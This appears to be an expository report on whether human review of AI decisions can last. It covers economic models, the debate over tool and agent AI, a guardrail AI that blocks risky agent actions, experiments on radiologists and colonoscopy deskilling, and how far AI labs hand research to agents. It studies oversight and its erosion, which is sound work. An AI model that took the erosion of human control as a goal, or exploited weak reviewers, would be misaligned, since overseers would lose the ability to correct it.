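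In a numerical example, good output is worth 100 dollars to the firm. Careful work always produces it, and careless work produces it 75 percent of the time. Careful work costs the worker 10 dollars' worth of effort, and careless work costs 6. The worker will take care only if the wage *w* for good output makes *w* − 10 at least 0.75*w* − 6, so the firm must pay 16 dollars and earns 84. If the firm instead accepted careless work and paid just enough to keep the worker, say 7 dollars, it would earn only 68 on average.

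Then AI cuts the effort of careless work from 6 dollars to 2 and leaves careful work at 10. The wage that makes care worthwhile doubles to 32 dollars, which would leave the firm with 68. Careless work costs the firm 3 dollars in wages and leaves it with 72, so the firm switches. Both sides end up worse off than before AI, as the firm's profit falls from 84 dollars to 72 and the worker's gain after effort falls from 6 dollars to 1. The firm may be unable to prevent this, because in the model workers who can adopt AI without permission will do so.

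Fahn and colleagues describe the resulting jobs as narrower and more standardized, with less discretion and less responsibility for verifying quality. A firm that redesigns its jobs this way confines its people, rather than its AI, to set tasks. But the result depends on the assumption about effort. An AI that made checking easier, for instance by showing which line of a pay slip each figure came from, would make careful work take less effort and could reverse the result.

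Keeping a reviewer capable also costs money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) claims that overseeing a machine wears away the abilities that oversight requires. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, gives a formula for a version of this claim in *The Institutional Window* (2026). The formula assumes that people keep their skill by working through cases themselves and lose it by merely approving them. The share of cases they have to work through is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast skill fades.

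In Bauer's calibration, radiologists whose AI fails in 10 percent of cases have to work through 92 percent of all cases themselves to maintain their skill. If the AI's failure rate fell to 1 percent and nothing else changed, the formula would give 99 percent, and the AI would save the radiologists almost no work. These figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that radiologists learn only when the AI fails. They also learn from colleagues, follow-up results and old cases with known answers. But a hospital has to pay for that training too, and a rival that doesn't care about its radiologists' unaided skill can save the money.

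### Leaving the decision with a person to keep her working

Bastani and Cachon consider the cost of rewarding effort with money. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider rewarding it with the authority to decide. In their model, an organization has to choose among several options without knowing which is best. An AI finds the organization's best option with probability *E*, at no cost. An employee finds her favorite option with a probability that depends on her effort. Her favorite is good for the organization, though usually not quite as good as the AI's choice.

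The human decision-maker works less when the AI has the final say, because her effort then affects the decision only if the AI finds nothing. When she has the final say, her effort determines the decision whenever it succeeds. Under either arrangement, she also works less as the AI improves.

Suppose the best loan terms are worth 1 to the bank and the officer's favorite terms are worth 0.9. The officer gets 1 from her own favorite terms and 0.5 from the AI's, and an effort of *e* reduces her payoff by *e*²/2. The effort that maximizes her payoff is then 1 − 0.5*E* if she decides and 1 − *E* if the AI decides.

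| Chance that the AI finds the best terms | Her effort if she decides | Her effort if the AI decides | Value to the bank if she decides | Value to the bank if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

If the AI succeeds half the time, the bank does better when the officer decides than when the AI does. It would do better still with no AI, because she would then make a full effort and the bank would get 0.90. Once the AI succeeds about 89 percent of the time, the bank does best by adopting it and letting it decide. In this example, the bank never does best by using the AI and leaving the officer in charge, however good the AI is. This is partly because the example assumes that the officer always finds good terms when she has no AI to rely on. Athey and colleagues show that having a person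 decide with AI help can be the best arrangement when the AI's quality affects her effort only weakly.

They also find cases in which an organization does best with an AI less reliable than it could have, or with a biased one whose suggestions the employee dislikes so much that she works harder to avoid them. A firm in this position would forgo the better AI for its own profit, without any agreement with its rivals. But this reason disappears as the technology improves, since the organization in their model would always give authority to a perfect AI. It also doesn't apply when the employee doesn't care which option is chosen, as with someone who checks 5,000 invoices a day, though a loan officer may care about the terms of a loan.

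### AI built only as a tool

If the trouble comes from people having to keep up with AI that acts, developers could build AI that only advises. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI for neglecting this possibility. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and reports the result, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. He thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so even a very capable AI could run as a tool.

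Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a larger version of the idea, called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, including services that develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product, and no single agent would have to run the whole system. He argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that effective oversight adds value rather than getting in the way. He also distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it. People who guide and monitor AI research can stay outside its fastest steps, so they need not slow it down. That would answer the bottleneck argument, but people would then supervise the process from outside ("on the loop") instead of taking part in it ("in the loop").

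Gwern's reply to Karnofsky depends on an economic premise and a technical one. Either could be true without the other, so they need to be considered separately.

The economic premise is that users will prefer agents, because an agent removes the slow and expensive person and people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only so that she can reach her destination. The argument is strong where speed decides who wins and results are quickly visible, as in trading and chess. Gwern notes that in chess contests between teams of people and computers, victories from about 2007 came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. The argument is weaker for mortgages, where deciding an hour sooner gains the bank little and a bad decision may not show for years. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may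 slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. A firm still has to weigh that pressure against the cost of errors.

The technical premise is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice, so it can do at least as well as a tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which a cautious customer would doubt. Gwern also argues, at greater length, that an AI learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. Similarly, a medical trial whose designers look at results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need.

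This longer argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that AI needs to make the final decision. An AI that chooses which of a million scans to study, or which ten documents to open before it writes a memo, is acting in Gwern's sense, even if a doctor or manager decides what happens next. The technical premise therefore supports giving AI freedom of action within a task, which a firm could do while leaving the final decision to a person. The division is less clear when the AI's useful actions have effects outside the task, as when it runs a laboratory experiment, sends an inquiry to a customer or spends money.

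Because Karnofsky treats executing an action as a separate step, anyone who has the tool can easily remove the limit by connecting its output to a program that carries out the action. Gwern adds that GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Whether an AI is a tool thus depends a good deal on the people who use it. Even without such a program, a tool can have large effects. For example, thousands of drivers can jam a side street by following the same directions, even though each is free to ignore them.

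In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building the limit into the AI itself. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The paper sets out a research plan and doesn't report a working system, so it doesn't show whether such an AI would match an agent at the same tasks. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

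One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate was above a set threshold. This would avoid the bottleneck of human review, because the AI can make these estimates at machine speed. People would remain the principal, since they would choose the threshold and could change it, but the AI would judge each action without a person examining it.

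### Commercial and legal reasons to keep control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the pressure to give up control is much weaker than these arguments suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that firms have a commercial reason to keep AI under control, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth deploying. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo pulled ahead while rivals with weaker safety records, such as Uber and Cruise, gave up. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

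The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though Cruise faced regulators as well as market pressure. California suspended its permits after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Crashes are also visible and can be traced to a company, whereas a sound applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses may never find out about the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also count access limits, monitoring and automatic shutoffs as forms of control, so a firm could follow their advice in full without having people review most of its output. Their argument gives better grounds for expecting firms to keep the power to stop a system than for expecting people to go on making its decisions.

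Liability gives firms a further reason to care about errors that harm others. If a bank has to compensate everyone its AI wrongly harms, review that prevents the harm saves the bank money. The strength of this incentive depends on the law. The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed directive on civil liability for AI in October 2025, as *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) records.

Liability might also help customers find professionals who still have their skills. When AI drafts an engineer's load calculation, the client can't tell from the document whether the engineer could have caught a mistake in it. Bauer suggests that a promise to pay damages can reveal this, because an engineer who has kept her skill catches more of the AI's errors and can expect to pay less than a colleague who has lost it. But if the client could prove fault only half the time, the promised sum would have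 to be about twice the loss to cover him, and courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a penalty. In Bauer's calibration, a sufficient promise is possible in two of ten combinations of occupation and common-law setting: software development and auditing in Britain. The calibration illustrates a model and doesn't measure what courts or clients do. The promise would mean nothing in some fields, such as German child protection, where the state takes on the liability.

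Insurance can weaken or preserve a bank's incentive to keep human review. If the premium is the same with or without review, the bank saves nothing on its insured losses by keeping its officers. An insurer could offer a discount for review, but it has reason to do so only if reviewed decisions lead to fewer claims, and it would first need evidence that people are really reading the files.

Company law works in a similar way. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, discusses a firm whose tax software updates its own advice when the tax code changes. The directors' duty to the company might require them to have human specialists check the updates. But if the software becomes better than the specialists, Fagan thinks directors could meet their duty just by making sure it stays better. Accountants, similarly, are not expected to check a calculator's results by hand. On this view,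 the directors remain responsible as principals, but they no longer have to have specialists check the updates once the checks stop adding accuracy.

Fagan's conclusion that this erosion of oversight is a matter of time is hard to avoid where the quality of decisions can be tested. Liability, insurance and directors' duties all reward fewer errors, so they become reasons to remove a human reviewer who introduces more errors than she corrects. But the conclusion is too quick for decisions whose quality nobody can measure. A board can test tax software against the tax code, but it has no comparable test for whether a lending policy treats people fairly.

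### When human review pays for itself

For a firm that cares only about money, human review is worth keeping if the losses it spares the firm itself exceed what the reviewer costs in wages, delays and her own mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a wrong recommendation in 1 percent of mortgage files, and each one that goes through costs the bank 18,000 dollars. An officer catches 80 percent of them, which saves an average of 144 dollars per file. She spends half an hour on each file, which costs 25 dollars. She also turns away one sound applicant in 200, losing the bank 2,000 dollars in profit each time, or 10 dollars per file. The review leaves the bank 109 dollars better off per file.

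If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1 percent, the officer saves only 14.40 dollars per file but still costs 35. The bank would drop the review at any error rate below about 0.24 percent, even if she needed no extra pay to stay alert. Her savings also depend on how often reviewers catch errors, which experiments can measure. At an error rate of 1 percent, an officer who caught 20 percent of the errors instead of 80 would save 36 dollars per file, only one dollar more than she costs.

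The cost of an error matters as much as its frequency. If each error cost the bank 180,000 dollars, the officer would save it 144 dollars per file even at an error rate of 0.1 percent. Human review should therefore last longest where a single mistake can be ruinous, provided the firm bears the loss. A bank that sells its loans and keeps only a tenth of the risk saves 14.40 dollars per file from her review at the original error rate, the same as if the AI had become ten times more reliable. It has no financial reason to keep her, although her work still prevents 144 dollars of harm per file.

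In the mortgage example, the delay from human review matters little. If the valuation of the house and the legal work take 20 days, nobody will change banks over a half-hour review. But AI may speed up the valuation and the legal work until the officer is the slowest part of the process. A shopper who pays by card already expects an answer within seconds, so a person can at most check a sample of payments afterward.

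A government can do little to stop error rates from falling, but it can change how much of the loss a firm bears. With the AI wrong in 0.1 percent of files and the officer as skilled as before, the bank would keep her only if each missed error cost it more than $43,750.

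## Experiments on how well people judge AI output

In the mortgage example, whether human review paid for itself depended on an assumption about how many of the AI's errors the officer catches. Experiments can replace that assumption with a measurement. The most useful ones compare the person alone, the AI alone, and the person deciding after seeing the AI's answer. If the person with the AI does worse than the AI alone, giving her the final say has made the decisions less accurate.

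### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. Each radiologist worked in four setups, seeing the X-ray by itself, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each of several medical conditions. It had no access to clinical histories.

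Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists also read every case, and the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with their average opinion.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists (the figure was two thirds in an earlier draft of the paper). Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and it made them about 4 percent slower. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent, so they could make good use of some extra information.

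The average combines gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made radiologists less accurate when they were already confident that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two mistakes, which they describe using odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A radiologist who weighs the evidence correctly starts from her own odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction. This ratio is how much more often the AI gives that prediction to patients with the disease than to patients without it. The researchers' model lets her weigh either part wrongly:

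log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(her own odds)

If the radiologists had weighed the evidence correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own opinion nearly full weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's prediction is four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If the prediction is independent evidence, the odds should rise to 1, or a probability of 50 percent. With the estimated weights, she would put the probability at about 30 percent.

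This is the opposite of automation bias, and by itself would only waste part of the AI's help. The second mistake, which causes the harm, is that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as new evidence, although the AI had looked at the same image. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put one patient's chance at 30 percent. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the AI's prediction adds no information, and the right answer is still 30 percent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice would reach 62 percent if she gave both opinions full weight, and about 40 percent if she used the estimated weights.

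Agarwal and colleagues checked this account by sorting the readings by the effect double counting should have. In a quarter of them, the AI should help even a radiologist who double counts, and it reduced her average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 23 percent, the AI should make a radiologist who double counts less accurate, and her error rose by 0.042. In the remaining 52 percent, where the theory makes no clear prediction, her error rose by 0.032. Weighted by how often they occur, these effects nearly cancel.

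In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), an essay in The Atlantic, the economist Autor and the Google executive Manyika write that the radiologists' accuracy declined. This overstates the result, since accuracy did not change on average. Autor and Manyika blame the tool, CheXpert, which its makers had designed to read scans in place of a radiologist. Two doctors who disagree can ask each other what they noticed, but CheXpert gave a number without reasons, so a radiologist could only accept its answer or keep her own.

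Double counting fits this explanation rather well. A radiologist who knew that the AI's output was based on the shadow she had already seen would have less reason to count it again. But the experiment didn't include a tool that explained its output, so it can't show that such a tool would have done better. Agarwal and colleagues instead conclude from the same data that each case should go either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to both.

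### When the combination beats either one alone

Radiology could be unusual, so it helps to look at many tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision.

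The researchers express each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual results. A positive number means the combination did better.

| What the combination is compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
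| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The person, where she is better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI, where it is better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first two rows show why supporters and critics of human review can both cite experiments. People usually do better with AI than without it, but on average an organization would have got more accurate results from either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

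The last two rows matter most for a human judge. In one of the pooled studies, people had help from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time, both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. People alone judged 55 percent of the reviews correctly, and with the AI they reached 69 percent, which is worse than the AI alone. With the birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

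If they are right, the value of a human judge depends on her staying better than the AI at the task. Once the AI overtakes her, the same arrangement would move from the fifth row of the table to the last. This is an inference, because the experiments compare different tasks at one time and did not follow any task as its AI improved, but it matches what happened in chess.

A decision task here means choosing from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does, and a creation task means producing something open-ended, such as text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks go better because the AI can do the routine parts while the person supplies the ideas. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks probably isn't. The result favors using AI to draft a memo over using it to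 advise on a yes-or-no decision.

In the pooled results, showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference. This is some evidence against Autor and Manyika's view that the trouble lies in unexplained answers. However, the explanations were of the kind AI could give before mid-2023, and most didn't let a doctor ask what the system had detected. The experiments also vary so much that their average predicts little about any one workplace. They measure accuracy, so they don't help with decisions that people want to keep because they have a right to make them.

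### Newer models

These findings come from earlier systems. CheXpert dates from 2019, and few of the pooled experiments could have used a language model that writes out its reasoning. Autor and Manyika cite two medical studies from 2025 as early evidence that newer models work better with people, but neither study tested a setup in which a person made the final decision.

They describe the first, published in PNAS, as a trial in which doctors reviewed the suggestions of five leading models on 2,133 medical cases and were more accurate than doctors or AI alone. But the study's researchers used a formula to combine diagnoses that doctors and models had made separately. The gain shows that doctors and models make different mistakes, but not whether a doctor can tell which of them is mistaken.

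The second study, in Nature, concerned AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. Autor and Manyika write that a doctor who used AMIE scored higher than a doctor alone on 30 of 32 measures, such as empathy and diagnosis. But the study compared AMIE working by itself with doctors. It is evidence that AI can outperform doctors in a text interview, but it doesn't show that doctors can judge AI's work well.

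Better models could make review easier or harder. A loan officer can ask a language model for its reasons for recommending refusal and check them against the file. But a better model can also produce convincing reasons for a wrong answer, and an officer less skilled than the model may not notice the error. A bank would have to test its own officers with its own model to find out which effect is larger.

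### Whether judges lose their skill

Even a person who judges better than the AI today might lose that advantage if using the AI weakens her skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four centers in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, the centers introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centers used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

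In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without its help. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so if the drop reflects a real loss of skill, long practice did not prevent it.

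The study had no control group of centers that went without AI in the same months, so something other than AI may have caused the drop in the detection rate. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the rate, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Its search found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skill.

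The harm to patients may also be smaller than the main figure suggests. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the AI arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062 per examination). But these are rare enough that the study could have missed a sizable change.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

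| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate, adjusting for the mix of patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

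The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained about 17 months of practice since the first phase, which might have hidden a decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were between 0.76 and 1.12 times what they had been before. That range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but includes smaller losses.

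Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone, and they mention a study in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such a system. If so, the doctors would be losing a habit more than an ability. But a person who judges AI output in a bank or hospital is more like the Polish doctors. She works with the AI every day and needs her own skill whenever it makes a mistake, so it wouldn't help her if that skill came back only after the AI was switched off.

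Other studies suggest that doctors can learn from AI. Pedersen and colleagues discuss one in which doctors' unassisted detection rates held up over three years of using AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for years, which would be needed to settle the question.

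### Dividing the work in breast screening

A hospital can also decide in advance how much human attention each case should get. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI sorted the scans for reading by either one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to this arrangement and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

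ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that early results showed 44 percent less reading work for radiologists and 29 percent more cancers found. Standard practice is two readings per scan, so a 44 percent reduction leaves an average of about 1.1 readings per scan.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The latest analysis therefore looked at the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which come to light between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without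 it, or about 82 women compared with 93.

The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference as a 12 percent reduction, but a gap of 11 women among more than 100,000 could easily be due to chance. The extra detections did not come with more false alarms, as epocrates reports that 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups correctly tested negative.

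MASAI is good evidence for a limited kind of AI use. Kissinger and his co-authors gave detecting breast cancer in mammograms as an example of a task where people should defer to AI, but in the trial at least one radiologist still read every scan. The AI mainly decided which scans needed a second radiologist, which is a discrete function. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved on the AI's answer. The AI also marked the scans, and the trial can't separate the benefit of that from the benefit of sorting them.

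### Remedies for weak review

People often suggest having the judge record her own answer before she sees the AI's. The radiology experiment tests this remedy indirectly, because some of the radiologists read the same patients with and without AI. One group always read them without AI first. Another read them in varying order, at least two weeks apart. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled these readings, the AI's predictions still did harm when the radiologist, reading unaided, had been confident that a condition was absent.

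The test is imperfect, since the unaided reading didn't come immediately before the AI's answer. But it suggests that forming an opinion first is not enough. That makes sense if the main problem is double counting, because the judge still has to work out how much the AI's answer adds to what she already knows. The remedy also requires a full unaided reading, and the radiologists took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, so the AI would save no labor. But it gives the judge daily practice without the AI, which might protect her skill.

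A formula can also combine a person's recorded first answer with the AI's. If one patient has a disease and another doesn't, CheXpert gives the sick patient the higher probability 85 percent of the time. A formula that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the radiologists' unaided answers and the AI's predictions does so 88 percent of the time. The radiologists' answers therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, even though most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI. But under this arrangement the formula makes the decision, using the radiologist's answer as evidence. A radiologist who disliked the formula's decisions might also exaggerate her answers to change them.

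Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance at a 120 dollar bonus, which rose with their accuracy, but this made no significant difference to the effect of the AI's predictions. Those who argue that oversight becomes more expensive as AI improves, because reviewers are harder to motivate, assume that a reviewer who tries will find the errors. These radiologists seem to have tried but still weighed the evidence wrongly.

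Sending only uncertain cases to people has better support. Agarwal and colleagues used their data on one condition to calculate whether each X-ray should be read by the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate division reduced the cost of errors and saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 of radiologist time per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every X-ray. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should read about half of them, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

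The researchers calculated this from experimental data and did not try the policy in a clinic. MASAI tested a more cautious version, in which people still read the easy cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The combinations did slightly better than either alone, but with so few experiments the difference could be chance. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and Moehring also supports the idea. To catch the AI's confident mistakes, a hospital would also need to check a random sample of the cases it leaves to the AI.

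In the radiology experiment, 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI's predictions. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would improve, but radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy tended to gain more. A hospital could also test its radiologists with and without AI and show the predictions only to those who benefit, if it had enough cases with known answers.

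Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to motivate reviewers. Planted errors would also measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches. None of the experiments above included this, but the radiology experiment suggests about how much it would cost. Five specialists had to read each case to establish the right answer. At 10 dollars per reading, that is 50 dollars per case, or 1,000 dollars for 20 planted errors.

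Twenty planted errors would be enough to expose a very poor reviewer. Someone who catches 80 percent of errors would find about 16 of them, while someone who catches 20 percent would find about four. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80 percent from one who catches 70 percent would take well over 100 planted errors. If the hospital plants an error in one file out of 20, the reviewer would have to go through more than 2,000 files. Meanwhile, somebody has to make sure that no planted error affects a real patient.

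### Fatigue, deadlines and employers

The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had no explicit time limit, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, which suggests that they made a normal effort. But the experiment doesn't show how well they would review an AI's output at the end of a ten-hour shift, or how well the loan officer would do with about two minutes per application and no extra time for difficult ones.

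Rare errors are also hard to study in a laboratory. If an AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a participant who reads 60 cases will see fewer than one error on average. To see how a loan officer handles 50 errors, researchers would need her to review about 5,000 files. At 25 dollars of her time per file, that would cost 125,000 dollars, or 1.25 million dollars if the error rate were 0.1 percent. It is much cheaper to use an AI that errs often, like the one that was wrong about a quarter of the hotel reviews. But frequent errors remind people to stay alert, so these experiments may overestimate the share of errors a reviewer would catch at work.

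An employer can also discourage people from overruling the AI. Suppose the loan officer has to write a justification each time she overrules it, and her manager counts how often she does so. She can blame the software if she approves a bad recommendation, but not if she overrules a good one. She may then approve recommendations that she would have rejected in an experiment where approving and rejecting each took one click. Pressure could also lead people to overrule an AI they agree with. For example, a doctor who fears a lawsuit for missing a cancer might order a follow-up that neither she nor the AI thinks necessary.

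Laboratory experiments may also underestimate people because they allow little time to learn an AI's weaknesses. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, but a radiologist who used the same system for two years and saw how her patients fared might learn where it tends to fail. Agarwal and colleagues note that studying such learning would require longer experiments.

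Trials in working clinics include the effects of tired doctors and full waiting rooms, but they can't show how much each matters. MASAI comes closest to the conditions in which a hospital would use AI. But its rules required at least one radiologist to read every scan, regardless of cost, and a hospital that has already cut its reading work by 44 percent may question whether to keep paying for the rest.

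## How much work and review people have handed to AI

Companies that write software with AI mostly set their own rules for human review and can drop them, unlike the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial, so they show what happens when reading the output is optional. They also use AI agents more than other industries. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of agent actions through Anthropic's public interface for developers.

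*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures on the companies that build the most advanced AI. It separates three things a company can hand to agents: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and each company chose what to publish. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI and tests AI systems. Apollo also has a point of view, since it wants governments to require more disclosure.

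### Doing the work

Companies have gone furthest in handing AI the work itself. By November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Neither figure measures results. Agents may write longer code than people would, and a day of agent effort may achieve more or less than a researcher's day. Pistillo and colleagues say the link between such counts and research progress is uncertain.

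Anthropic also publishes a measure of who runs each task, using a scale from the research organization Epoch AI with six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

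If 26 percent was at AL4 and more than 90 percent at AL3 or above, then at least 64 percent was at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely. Even at AL4, a person is supposed to approve the output. By Anthropic's account, people remain the principal for all of this work and, at least formally, the judge. Still, the share at AL4 rose very fast, from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

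Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. A model might wrongly rate Claude as leading a task because Claude wrote a thorough plan, or miss a conversation in which an engineer changed the plan. Such errors would distort the estimated share of work Claude leads more than the trend in that share, unless employees also changed how they keep records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators.

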